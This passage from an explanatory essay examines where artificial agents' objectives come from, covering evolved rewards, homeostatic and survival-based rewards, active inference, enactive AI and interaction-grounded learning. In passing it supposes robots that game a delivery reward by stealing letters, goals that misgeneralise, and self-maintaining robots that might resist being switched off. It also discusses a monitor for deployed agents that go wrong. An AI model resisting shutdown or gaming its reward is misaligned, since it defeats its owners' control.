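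This is right about where the particular goals come from, but most of those goals are only means. The middle room is useful to the robot for keeping its options open, just as the charger was useful to the mail robot for delivering mail. One can check this by building walls around the middle room until it offers fewer options than a corner. If the robot then goes elsewhere, the room was only a means to empowerment. If it keeps going to the middle, it has acquired a goal of its own, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. That would be a goal nobody chose, but most people would say the robot had learned the wrong thing rather than found its purpose.

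An agent might also "find" a purpose by noticing what it already does. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, built an agent that starts with no notion of its goals, observes itself in action, and concludes that it behaves as if it were trying to bring about certain states. It can then work out which events help or hinder those goals, and a further mechanism lets it act on them. Botelho and colleagues add that such goals may only be a way for the system to interpret itself and need not drive its behaviour. In either case, something else had already given the behaviour a direction before the agent observed it.

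The objection is right that people who write a general formula decide what counts as better, but the reply is also right that the environment determines what the agent will actually seek, which those people may be unable to predict. Whether this counts as finding a purpose depends on how strictly the term is defined. If an agent has to choose its own final standard, none of these agents qualifies. No animal qualifies either, since no animal chose to find food rewarding when hungry, though an animal's formula, unlike these agents' formulas, was not written by a person.

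## Can evolution supply the objective?

Animals find food rewarding because ancestors that enjoyed eating left more descendants than those that didn't. Perhaps selection could produce a reward for an artificial agent in the same way, so that the designer wouldn't have to specify one.

Suppose the office manager has fifty mail robots. Each has a built-in rule that assigns a reward to each combination of room and battery level, and over a month the robot learns to collect as much of that reward as it can. This learning is the inner loop. At the end of the month, the manager counts the letters each robot has delivered and installs the rules of the best ten, with small random changes, in the next fifty robots. This selection is the outer loop. She uses the letter count only to choose the next robots' rules, and the robots never receive it.

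### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which built-in reward such a search should look for. They call it the optimal reward function, and Singh and colleagues later gave it a formal definition:

r* = the r in R that maximises E[F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions the agent could have. The history h is everything that happens in the lifetime of an agent that learns with reward r in an environment drawn at random from some collection. F is the fitness function, which gives each history a score, and E is the average over environments and chance events. So r* is the reward whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average, and it need not measure fitness itself.

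R also contains rewards based directly on fitness, so the best reward in R can't do worse than those. Whether it does better depends on the learner's limits. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also wants food and sex.

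### Hunger and thirst

In the hungry-thirsty experiment of 2009, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with barriers. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, but the two corners vary from one lifetime to the next. Eating stops hunger for one step. Drinking stops thirst for longer, because thirst returns with a probability of only 0.1 per step. A thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness goes up by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry, and drinking doesn't directly add to it.

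The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 on every step that it is also thirsty. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so it saves a hungry agent about 0.4, slightly less than the 0.5 the agent usually gets for a meal. If the reward simply tracked fitness, the two numbers in each row would be the same.

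The penalty for thirst makes it easier for the agent to learn to drink. If only eating were rewarded, a thirsty agent beside the food would have to wander to the water, drink, wander back and eat before it had any evidence that drinking was useful. With the penalty, its reward improves as soon as it drinks.

Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty mattered a lot. With a penalty of 0.4 instead of 0.04, a drink would be worth about as much as eight meals, and the agent would have little reason to leave the water. Some rewards in the search kept agents free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but those agents didn't eat often enough.

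The bottom row of the table looks odd, since a well-fed agent gets more reward if it is thirsty. But an evolved reward can contain accidental values, and this may be one. Agents were so rarely free of hunger that the search had little data for separating good values for those states from bad ones.

### When rewarding the goal fails

The gap between fitness and the best reward can be much larger. In a later experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three dead-end corridors. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches the worm's location, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

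- With a reward only for eating, the bird ate about 1 worm.
- Moving at random, it ate about 61.
- With the best reward, it ate about 409.

The first bird failed because it planned with a faulty model of the world. It assumed that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found it before, and got stuck. The best reward gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same place. This made it search the corridors systematically, even though its model was still wrong.

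In a third experiment, the boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than other situations in which the agent was hungry. So the agent spent 10,000 steps practising on empty boxes, which a psychologist might call play, and could eat as soon as food arrived. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness.

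These searches produced something like the curiosity that designers write by hand, but with the researchers' help. For the bird, the researchers guessed that persistent exploration would be useful, built a measure of it, and left the search to choose two weights. They had also written F, which counted meals. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, explicitly describes choosing an agent's internal reward as a way of optimising the designer's goals.

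Even with a faster search, somebody would still have to choose the score used to compare candidates. This is true whether a language model writes candidate reward functions as code and revises the ones that score best, or a second learning algorithm adjusts the agent's whole learning rule.

### Death as the only feedback

Selection can also work without anyone computing a score. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They put a population of agents in a simulated world where the agents could eat, reproduce and die.

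As Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, describe the design, each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network chooses where to move, and it changes as the agent learns. The evaluation network rates how good the current situation is, and it never changes during the agent's life. The learning signal is the difference between two successive ratings:

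r = rating now − rating one step ago

A rise in the rating makes the agent more likely to repeat its last move in similar situations, and a fall makes it less likely to. Nothing outside the agent corrects the ratings. An agent that inherits a high rating for standing next to a carnivore will learn to approach carnivores, and will probably die before it can pass the rating on.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. But they reported few of their settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation with their own settings and ran each kind of agent 4,000 times. Each run ended when the last agent died, or after 2,000 steps.

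| Kind of agent | Average length of a run |
|---|---|
| Inherits its networks and learns | 1,075 steps |
| Learns but inherits nothing | 1,015 steps |
| Neither learns nor inherits | 905 steps |
| Moves at random | 864 steps |
| Inherits its networks but doesn't learn | 837 steps |

Learning and evolution together did best again, but inheritance added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved alone. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random, possibly because the limit of 2,000 steps leaves little time for selection to act. These runs therefore can't show what evolution would achieve over a long period. Replacing both networks with short lists of if-then rules added about 200 steps, which suggests that the form of the agent's policy mattered more here than whether it inherited its goals.

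The journalist Kevin Kelly, who interviewed Ackley for *Out of Control*, reports that Ackley was looking for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" and settled on death. When an agent starves, its death doesn't show which of several hundred moves was the mistake, and only the population can change as a result, since the dead agent can't learn. The inherited evaluation network makes up for this by giving each living agent a signal at every step, although that signal is only as good as the selection that shaped the network.

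Kelly also describes how Ackley tried to improve on his evolved agents. Ackley noticed that they were ignoring a couple of resources, so he edited their genes to make them use those resources. The edited agents did better as individuals than any before them, but their population stayed smaller than the evolved one and was always endangered. Ackley doubted that it could last more than 300 generations. Kelly gives no figures to check this against, but the story shows how easily a designer can choose the wrong measure of success, even in a world whose rules he wrote himself.

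Even a good inherited evaluation can become outdated when the world changes. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) addresses this by letting agents' reward functions change while they learn. In a simple simulated ecosystem, the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but turned out to be harmful, and responded appropriately to new items. The researchers didn't adjust the rewards during the run, but they did choose the survival challenges the agents faced.

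### Adding relatives to the reward

Other researchers skip the selection and write its expected result into the reward. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, start from the biological idea that an organism can also spread its genes by helping relatives that carry them. They give each agent a string of artificial genes and the reward

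own payoff + Σ (h × other agent's payoff)

where h is the share of gene positions at which the two agents match.

They tested this in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. A selfish player never cooperates. Under the new reward, cooperation is worthwhile when hb is greater than c, where h is the fraction of genes the two players share. This matches Hamilton's rule in biology. For example, if c is 1 and b is 3, an agent should help another that shares half its genes but not one that shares a sixth. In an experiment with 64 agents, each with a different set of six genes, the agents learned to behave this way. When the reward contained only their own payoffs, they all stopped cooperating.

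The agents' behaviour follows almost directly from the formula, so the experiment shows that they can learn from this reward, but it does not test whether selection would produce it. No agent was born or died, and Rosseau and colleagues set the costs, the benefits and the measure of relatedness. They leave reproduction and mutation to future work.

Their choice of how to measure relatedness can change whom the agents help. With two variants of each gene, two strangers chosen at random match at half the positions on average, so they should cooperate whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. Biologists usually count only the similarity beyond the population's average. Under that measure, the strangers' relatedness is zero and they shouldn't cooperate at all.

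### Whether selection removes the designer

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, the designer's contribution is F, a line of code. If somebody reversed its sign, the search would keep the rewards whose agents went hungry most often. Ackley and Littman's world has no such line, so there is no sign to reverse. Agents whose networks help them reproduce leave more copies, so those networks become more common as a matter of arithmetic. Selection by death and reproduction therefore has a direction that nobody had to write, which none of the formulas for curiosity or empowerment had.

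Selection only favours agents that leave more copies of themselves, and the rules of the world determine what an agent has to do to leave them. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo built a world where a move uses 0.3 units of energy, a plant restores up to 100, and an agent needs 60 to reproduce. They also chose how far carnivores can see and how often new ones appear. If they had made plants drain energy instead, selection would have favoured agents that avoided plants.

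An office manager could use such rules to get her letters delivered, by building a world in which robots gain energy only by making deliveries and letting selection act on them. But she would then have put a reward for delivering mail into the rules of the world, and it could fail in the same ways as other rewards. For example, the robots might steal letters from each other's trays. Even if they didn't, they could still end up with a misgeneralised goal, like the CoinRun agent.

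With simulated selection, the designer no longer has to say which behaviour is good, but she has to build a world in which the behaviour she wants leads to survival. This is worthwhile if the world is easier to describe than the behaviour. It also gives her less control, because the outcome depends on what all the other agents do.

Defenders of the evolutionary approach can reply that natural selection also depends on rules, but nobody specified them. An animal seeks water because drinking is rewarding. Drinking is rewarding because the body has to keep its water within certain limits, and it does this because ancestors that failed to do so died. They died because cells stop working without water, which is a fact of chemistry rather than somebody's preference. On this view, objectives ultimately come from the physical conditions for life.

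In a simulation, an agent dies when its energy reaches zero because a programmer wrote that rule. If she deleted it, the agent would carry on with an energy of −50. Nobody can remove an animal's need for energy. This difference explains how an objective could arise without a designer, but it doesn't make survival the right objective for a robot that is supposed to deliver mail. A physical robot falls between the simulated agent and the animal because people write its program, but its battery runs down regardless of what they write.

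## Can staying in working order serve as the objective?

Perhaps a physical robot could learn what to do from the need to keep its battery charged. In 1948, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that adapted on a similar principle. He built it by wiring together four Royal Air Force bomb control units. Each unit had a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position, and a push on one magnet could disturb the others.

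The four magnet positions were the machine's *essential variables*, internal quantities that must stay within bounds for a system to keep working. According to Strix Research, a website that retells Ashby's design, if a magnet swung more than about 45° from the centre, a relay closed and a switch began to step through 25 positions, whose electrical settings came from a table of random numbers. The switch stopped when the magnet came back within bounds. With one switch per unit, the machine had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations to try.

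Each unit therefore learned from a single bit, in bounds or out of bounds. The bit indicated which state to leave, because only being out of bounds led to a change, but it didn't indicate what to change. An editor's introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares the random resets to mutations in evolution. The machine discarded settings that sent it out of bounds and kept settings that held it steady. But Ashby had decided what counted as out of bounds. If he had wired the relay to close when a magnet was near the centre, the machine would have searched for settings that held the magnets at the sides.

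Random search works well only if good settings are common or the machine can test its parts separately. Suppose a machine has 20 on-off switches and only one combination keeps it stable. If it resets all 20 whenever anything is wrong, it needs about a million tries on average. If each switch has its own essential variable and resets only when that variable is out of bounds, the machine needs about six rounds.

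### Reward as a return to balance

An animal gets a more detailed signal, because it can feel whether a meal has made it less hungry. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a reward out of this. They start from a *set point*, the ideal value of an internal variable such as blood sugar, and define the animal's drive, D, as its distance from the set point. The reward is the amount by which that distance falls:

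r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 3. At level 6, eating takes the animal to 9, so the distance falls from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. At level 9, eating takes it to 12, so the distance rises from 1 to 2 and the reward for the same meal is −1. The value of food follows from the animal's condition, so the designer doesn't have to assign it.

With several variables, Keramati and Gutkin raise each distance to a power n, add the results, and take the m-th root of the total. If n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, the reward reproduces some familiar features of animal behaviour. For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, a meal of 3 gives a reward of 15 to an animal that is 4 short of food and 9 to one that is 3 short, so hunger makes food more rewarding. If the second animal is also 4 short of water, the reward for its meal falls to about 2.4, so thirst makes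 food less rewarding.

The definition also gives a reason to discount the future. Write D₀ for the distance at the start, D₁ for the distance one step later, and so on. The return is then

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

If the discount factor γ is below 1, an agent that maximises its reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set point. If γ is 1, the gains and losses along the way cancel, and the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. An agent that nearly starves and then recovers scores the same as one that stayed well fed. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable. That follows from their choice to reward changes in distance. An agent penalised at every step for the distance itself could do without discounting.

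Because the agent learns, it can also act before anything is wrong. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A thermostat couldn't do this, because it reacts only after the temperature has changed. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced its total deviation.

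### When the body misjudges

The reward depends on an estimate that can be wrong. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same water straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain calculates the reward from taste and smell before the body has absorbed anything. This would explain why animals seek saccharin, which contains no calories. To model overeating, the researchers gave very tasty food a fixed bonus on top of its effect on hunger, and the simulated eater settled permanently above its set point. In the terms used earlier, its training objective differed from the purpose of keeping the body in balance.

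Keramati and Gutkin treat the set point as something that evolution adjusts. For a robot, a person has to choose it, and the caretaker and the technician would choose opposite ends of the battery's scale. The reward formula would be the same for both, so the set point determines whether the robot is rewarded for charging the battery or draining it.

Some biologists doubt that bodies have set points. They think body weight, for instance, may simply settle where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that a drive function can describe any such balance if its lowest point is where the system settles. This is a good defence of their mathematics, but it makes set points very easy to attribute, since the same method would give a drive to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

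The approach has nonetheless been productive in biology. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to eating over long periods, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses it to study the brain's response to salt.

### Survival as the reward

Perhaps a designer could avoid choosing a set point by rewarding survival directly. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, begins with a single bit, an "alive flag" that is 1 while the agent lives and 0 once it is dead. The agent should maximise its chance of keeping the flag at 1 for as long as possible. Along a given course of events, that chance is the product of the chances of surviving each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the form reinforcement learning needs, so the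 reward for each step is

r = log P(alive at the next step)

Yoshida tested this in a grid of three by three squares, the same size as the mail robot's building. The agent's battery held up to 100 units and lost one at every step. Eating one kind of object added 5 units, while eating the other kind halved the agent's chance of survival. The agent didn't know at first which was which. Its chance of surviving also depended on its battery level, as in these examples without poison:

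| Battery level | Chance of surviving the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0 |
| 50 | 90% | −0.1 |
| 30 | 41% | −0.9 |
| 100 | 20% | −1.6 |

An agent that moved at random typically died within 25 steps. The trained agent lived longer, kept its battery near 60 and usually ate no poison, although it never received a positive reward for food.

But this objective again contains a set point. Yoshida chose a bell-shaped survival curve with its peak at 60, and the logarithm of that curve is −(E − 60)²/1000, where E is the battery level. The agent was therefore penalized in proportion to the squared distance between its battery level and 60. If he had put the peak at 20, the same agent would have learned to keep its battery low. Yoshida wrote this curve himself, whereas an animal's survival curve depends on how its body works.

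The reward also differs slightly from survival. Yoshida shows that maximising the reward maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, and this bound isn't always highest for the policy that survives most often. Suppose a cautious policy always gives the agent a 50% chance of lasting the day, while a risky one gives it a 90% chance on half of all days and a 20% chance on the others. The risky policy keeps the agent alive more often, on 55% of days on average. But the average logarithm of its survival probability is −0.86, against −0.69 for the cautious policy, so the agent learns the cautious one.

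These rewards are all zero or negative, so if the designer stopped counting them at death, an agent in a bad enough state could also gain by dying sooner, like the mail robot that did best by draining its battery. Yoshida's derivation avoids this by adding up rewards over a fixed number of steps.

An agent can't learn from its own death, so it needs to know its chance of survival beforehand. Yoshida assumes that either the body or the learning program has this information, and suggests that evolution could supply it.

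### Surprise and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a more general objective, which he thinks all organisms share. According to his free energy principle, organisms stay alive by keeping *surprise* low. In information theory, the surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of being in it. Organisms usually can't calculate surprise directly, so they minimise free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. *Active inference* applies this to behaviour. An organism predicts what it will sense, and when a prediction fails, it can either revise its model or act until its senses match the prediction.

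Keramati and Gutkin connect Friston's theory to their own. If an animal is most likely to be at its set point, and the probability of any other state falls off as e^(−D), where D is drive, then surprise equals drive plus a constant. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, which extends their model, also describes both learning and choosing as ways of minimising surprise. But Keramati and Gutkin's agent can't learn without a separate reward, which Friston's theory doesn't have.

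The best-known objection is that an agent that tries to minimize surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Nothing unexpected would happen to it, but animals don't live like that.

Friston, Thornton and Clark answered in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what the organism expects. A creature that expects to be fed finds a dark room more surprising as it gets hungrier. Suppose the mail robot's model gives a probability of 0.9 to a battery level of 3 or more, and 0.1 to anything lower. If the robot stays in the dark room, its surprise jumps from 0.11 to 2.3 when the battery drops below 3, so it has a reason to leave for the charger.

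This reply works, but only by changing what "expect" means. If the robot estimated its probabilities from experience, then after a long spell with a low battery it would come to expect a low battery and no longer have a reason to leave. The expectation has to stay fixed whatever happens, which makes it a preference. It also has to cover more than the battery, or the robot will move to the charger room, turn off the light and stay there. Later versions of active inference add a value for information, so the agent has a reason to explore until it has nothing left to learn. The agent's builder still has to write down the fixed expectations, and a technician could write one for an empty battery.

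### Neurons that play Pong

Brett Kagan and colleagues tested the idea on living cells in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022). They grew human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simplified game of Pong. Electrical pulses represented the position of the ball, and activity in certain areas of the culture moved the paddle. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular pulse. When it missed, they received about four seconds of stimulation at random places and times. If neurons act to make their input predictable, they should learn to hit the ball.

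The cultures improved within a 20-minute session, although they still played poorly. The researchers compared them with cells that weren't neurons and with electrodes without cells. They also tested neurons without the random stimulation, either pausing the input after a miss or letting the game continue uninterrupted. Only the neurons with the full feedback improved reliably, so receiving information about the ball wasn't enough.

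I find the evidence that the cells learned something more convincing than the explanation that they did so by minimising surprise. The random stimulation lasted much longer than the regular pulse, so the two differed in more than predictability. The noise might also have worked like the switches in the homeostat, disturbing the connections that led to a miss and leaving alone those that led to a hit. The cells would then drift toward patterns that hit the ball, without minimising surprise in any richer sense.

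Much of the published criticism concerned the word "sentience". Balci and colleagues objected to it in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), since getting better at a game doesn't show that the cells feel anything. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues later reported in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (2024) that the cultures improved more than standard reinforcement learning programs given a similarly small amount of play.

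Kagan and colleagues didn't give the neurons a reward in the usual sense or write their learning rule. If their theory is right, the cells already tended to avoid unpredictable input. But hitting or missing the ball didn't matter to the cells in itself, and the researchers chose to deliver noise after a miss. Under the same theory, cultures that received noise after every hit should have learned to miss.

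### The enactive claim

Some philosophers and biologists think that this kind of built-in direction requires more than a learning rule. *Enactive* theories treat perception and thought as things an organism does as it interacts with the world, and they derive norms, or standards of success and failure, from the organism's need to keep itself going. A bacterium has to take in sugar to go on rebuilding itself, so sugar is good for it whether or not anyone is watching. On the strict version of this view, things can go well or badly only for a system that has to maintain itself.

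In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) use this view to assess existing AI. (Sutton also proposed the reward hypothesis.) They ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses is its own. Supervised learning meets neither condition, since people label the right answers. A controller that steers toward a target can measure its error at each moment, and a reinforcement learning agent can judge whether a whole course of action turned out well, but in both cases somebody else supplied the standard. Rafiee and Sutton think active inference and intrinsic rewards come closer, but they conclude that no artificial system yet draws its norms from its own organisation.

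On this view, it matters that a programmer can delete a simulated agent's need for energy, but nobody can remove an animal's. But the need to survive doesn't determine most of what an agent does. The mail robot can carry a letter from the charger to the mail room and return using eight of its ten units of battery. It could also visit any other room and get back, or stay where it is. All of these keep it running, so the need to survive gives it no reason to deliver the letter, and a reason not to if the corridors are at all risky. People also pursue many goals that don't help them survive, and some knowingly die for a cause.

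Defenders can reply that an organism maintains its habits, skills and relationships as well as its body, and that these could support more specific norms. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but suggest battery level, hardware and learned competence as candidates. These would lead to quite different robots. A robot that maintained its competence might practise deliveries for years, but only if somebody had first taught it to deliver. Any of these robots might also resist being switched off, which its owner would presumably not want.

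### Coherence as a second drive

Two proposals from 2026 look instead at how well an agent and its environment fit together. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) starts from actions that make a situation easier to deal with, such as tidying a desk before work. Skilled Tetris players also do this when they rotate falling pieces on the screen, though they could rotate them in their heads. In an example from philosophy, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes a museum's address in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory.

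Actions like these bring no immediate reward, so an ordinary learning agent may take a long time to discover that they help. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore propose a second drive alongside reward, which they call coherence. To express it, they replace the ordinary numbers inside the agent with complex numbers, each of which has a size and an angle, or phase. Call one feature of the environment φ and the weight that the agent gives it w. Their product has

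real part = |w||φ| cos(θ), imaginary part = |w||φ| sin(θ)

where θ is the difference between their phases. The real part is the value that the agent tries to increase, and the imaginary part represents its confusion. If the sizes are 2 and 3, the results are:

- at 0°, a value of 6 and no confusion;
- at 60°, a value of 3 and confusion of about 5.2;
- at 90°, a value of 0 and confusion of 6;
- at 180°, a value of −6 and no confusion.

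An agent can thus gain value by aligning the phases, even if its reward stays the same. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe moments of coherence as those when the imaginary part is zero, but as the last line shows, it is also zero when agent and environment are exactly opposed. An agent that only removed confusion could end up opposed to its environment, so it has to track the real part as well.

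They also think their agent would avoid the dark room, because it needs confusion to resolve in order to gain value. But such an agent might create confusion just to resolve it, like someone who messes up a desk in order to tidy it again. Ruling this out would require specifying how much value the agent loses when it creates confusion. The paper includes no algorithm or experiment that could settle the point, and leaves the technical development to later work.

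Coherence also doesn't determine which fit is good. The weights represent what the agent values. A robot that wants a full battery and one that wants an empty battery could each arrange the building to suit itself and reach perfect alignment. Harutyunyan and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they intend coherence to support the pursuit of reward.

### Measuring how tightly agent and environment fit

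Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose a measure that researchers can calculate from recorded behaviour. They call it *bipredictability*:

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

S is what the agent observes, A is its action, and S′ is what it observes next. As before, H is entropy and I is mutual information. The measure is high when one can predict S′ from S and A, and infer S and A from S′. Empowerment measures what an agent could control, regardless of what it does.

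P can't exceed one half, because the shared information can't be larger than either H(S′) or H(S) + H(A). Twice the shared information is therefore at most the sum of all three entropies.

Suppose the mail robot walks clockwise around a block of four rooms forever, and an observer looks in at a random moment. The robot's current room and next room each have 2 bits of uncertainty, and either one determines the other, so they share 2 bits. If the observer records every action as "clockwise", the actions have no uncertainty, and P is 2/4, or 0.5. If the observer records them as north, east, south and west, the actions have 2 bits of uncertainty, and P is 2/6, or 0.33. The robot takes the same route in both cases, and it would score the same if it walked counterclockwise.

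Hafez and colleagues measured P at about 0.33 in 21 trained agents controlling a simulated "half cheetah". In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues report about 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions. They interpret the agents' lower value as an effect of agency, because an action that depends on an observation adds uncertainty to the total without adding much shared information. The four-room example shows the same effect, but also that the size of the effect can depend on the choice of action labels.

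The companion paper proposes three tests for agency. The observation must not fully determine the action, the action must affect what follows, and predicting forwards must leave a different amount of uncertainty than inferring backwards. A robot that tosses a coin at every step to decide which way to walk around the block passes all three. These tests may identify systems that act, but they don't show that a system is trying to achieve anything.

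Hafez and colleagues mainly want to use P to notice when a deployed agent starts to go wrong. They disturbed each of the 21 agents in eight ways, for example by adding noise to its sensors or increasing gravity. A monitor that tracked P and three related quantities detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for a monitor that tracked reward. It also detected them about four times as fast.

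The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first monitor tracked four quantities instead of one and so had more chances to raise a false alarm. Each monitor raised an alarm when a quantity strayed more than three standard deviations from its usual level. With roughly 700 measurements after the disturbance in each trial, a quantity that varied randomly along a bell curve would pass that threshold about twice by chance. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure false alarms on separate undisturbed runs, so it is hard to know how much of the first monitor's advantage is real.

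They also don't treat a higher P as better. The monitor raises an alarm if P falls, which could mean that the agent has lost control of its environment, or if P rises, which could mean that its behaviour has become rigid. It compares P with the level it recorded while the agent was working normally. These agents had learned their behaviour from an ordinary reward for running, and if their designers had rewarded running backwards, the monitor would have recorded that as normal.

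The companion paper also tested the measure on conversations between language models. P correlated positively with the measured similarity of successive messages in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's ratings of their quality in only 15.

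## How little must the feedback say?

Measuring how well an agent fits its environment doesn't show which outcomes are better, but people near the agent often know. People watching the mail robot may sigh, nod or walk away depending on whether it did what they wanted, but nobody has told the robot what these reactions mean.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this situation. In each round, the learner sees a context, takes one of a fixed number of actions and receives feedback. The action also earns a *latent reward*, 1 for success and 0 for failure, which the learner never sees. The feedback depends on that reward, but nothing marks the feedback as good or bad. It can be as detailed as a sound recording or a brain scan. One of the paper's examples is a smart speaker that has to learn how its owner expresses annoyance.

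Suppose the mail robot now sorts letters into ten pigeonholes, only one of which is right for each letter. The context is the address, and the action is the choice of pigeonhole. After each letter, a clerk hums or whistles, making one sound if the letter is in the right place and the other if it isn't. At first the robot doesn't know what the sounds mean or where any letter belongs.

### Learning the code and the task together

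The learner needs a *reward decoder*, a function ψ (psi) that uses the feedback to estimate the latent reward as a number between 0 and 1. It searches for a decoder and a policy at the same time. Xie and colleagues have it maximise the policy's average decoded reward minus that of a policy the designer knows to be bad, such as choosing at random. Without this subtraction, a decoder that outputs 1 for every sound would make every policy look perfect.

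This difference has a simple form. Let D₁ be the decoder's average output after a success and D₀ its average output after a failure. A policy that succeeds in a share V of rounds has an average decoded reward of

V D₁ + (1 − V) D₀ = D₀ + V(D₁ − D₀)

If the bad policy succeeds in a share B of rounds, its average is D₀ + B(D₁ − D₀). Subtracting the second average from the first gives

score = (V − B)(D₁ − D₀)

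The factor V − B is the policy's advantage over the bad one. D₁ − D₀ measures the decoder's quality, from 1 if it is always right to −1 if it is always wrong. The subtraction works only if D₁ and D₀ are the same for every policy, so Xie and colleagues assume that the feedback depends only on the latent reward. A clerk who whistled whenever the robot used the top shelf would break this assumption.

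The score is also positive when both factors are negative. A robot that has the sounds backwards, and so puts every letter in a wrong pigeonhole, has V = 0 and a decoder quality of −1. Random sorting is right one time in ten, so this robot scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1), or 0.1. A robot that has everything right scores (1 − 0.1) × 1, or 0.9. The learner therefore prefers the correct solution, by a margin that depends on how often random choice succeeds.

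| Pigeonholes | Random choice succeeds | Score of the correct solution | Score of the inverted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, one of them right | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Three, one of them right | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two, one of them right | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ten, nine of them right | 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With two pigeonholes the scores tie, and the learner can't tell success from failure. The result is worse in the last row, where a letter may go anywhere except into one pigeonhole that leads to a shredder. A robot that still assumes that choosing at random works badly will conclude that the rare sound means success, and it will learn to shred every letter.

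Xie and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and guessed which one it was. It then saw another picture, which showed a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong, but it wasn't told what either picture meant. After 60,000 rounds of random guesses, it named 82% of digits correctly. A learner that saw the reward for each guess reached 86%, and one that saw the correct answer every time reached 91%. Hiding the reward therefore lowered accuracy by only four percentage points, though this feedback was unusually clear.

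With too little data, the inverted solution can look better than the correct one by chance. The version of the method that learns while it works therefore acts at random until it has enough data to rule this out. In the digit test, it made 4,000 random guesses first.

### Why sorting the feedback isn't enough

A simpler learner could ignore its own actions, sort the feedback pictures into two groups, and treat the rarer group as success. That would be enough for the ones and zeros, but Xie and colleagues built ten variants of the task in which no such method can always work. In the third variant, for example, a correct guess brings a picture of a 3, and a wrong guess brings one of the other nine digits with equal probability. If the guesses are random, a tenth are correct, so every digit makes up a tenth of the feedback. This is true in all ten variants, so the learner can't tell from the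 pictures alone which digit means success.

A learner that takes its actions into account can find out which digit means success. If it guesses that a 3 means success, it can find a policy that produces a 3 every time, which scores 0.9. If it guesses a 7, the best it can do is answer wrong every time and get a 7 one time in nine, which scores about 0.01. The 3 stands out because the learner can produce it reliably by responding correctly to what it sees.

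### Two proofs of impossibility

Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, give two short examples to show that learning is impossible without further assumptions.

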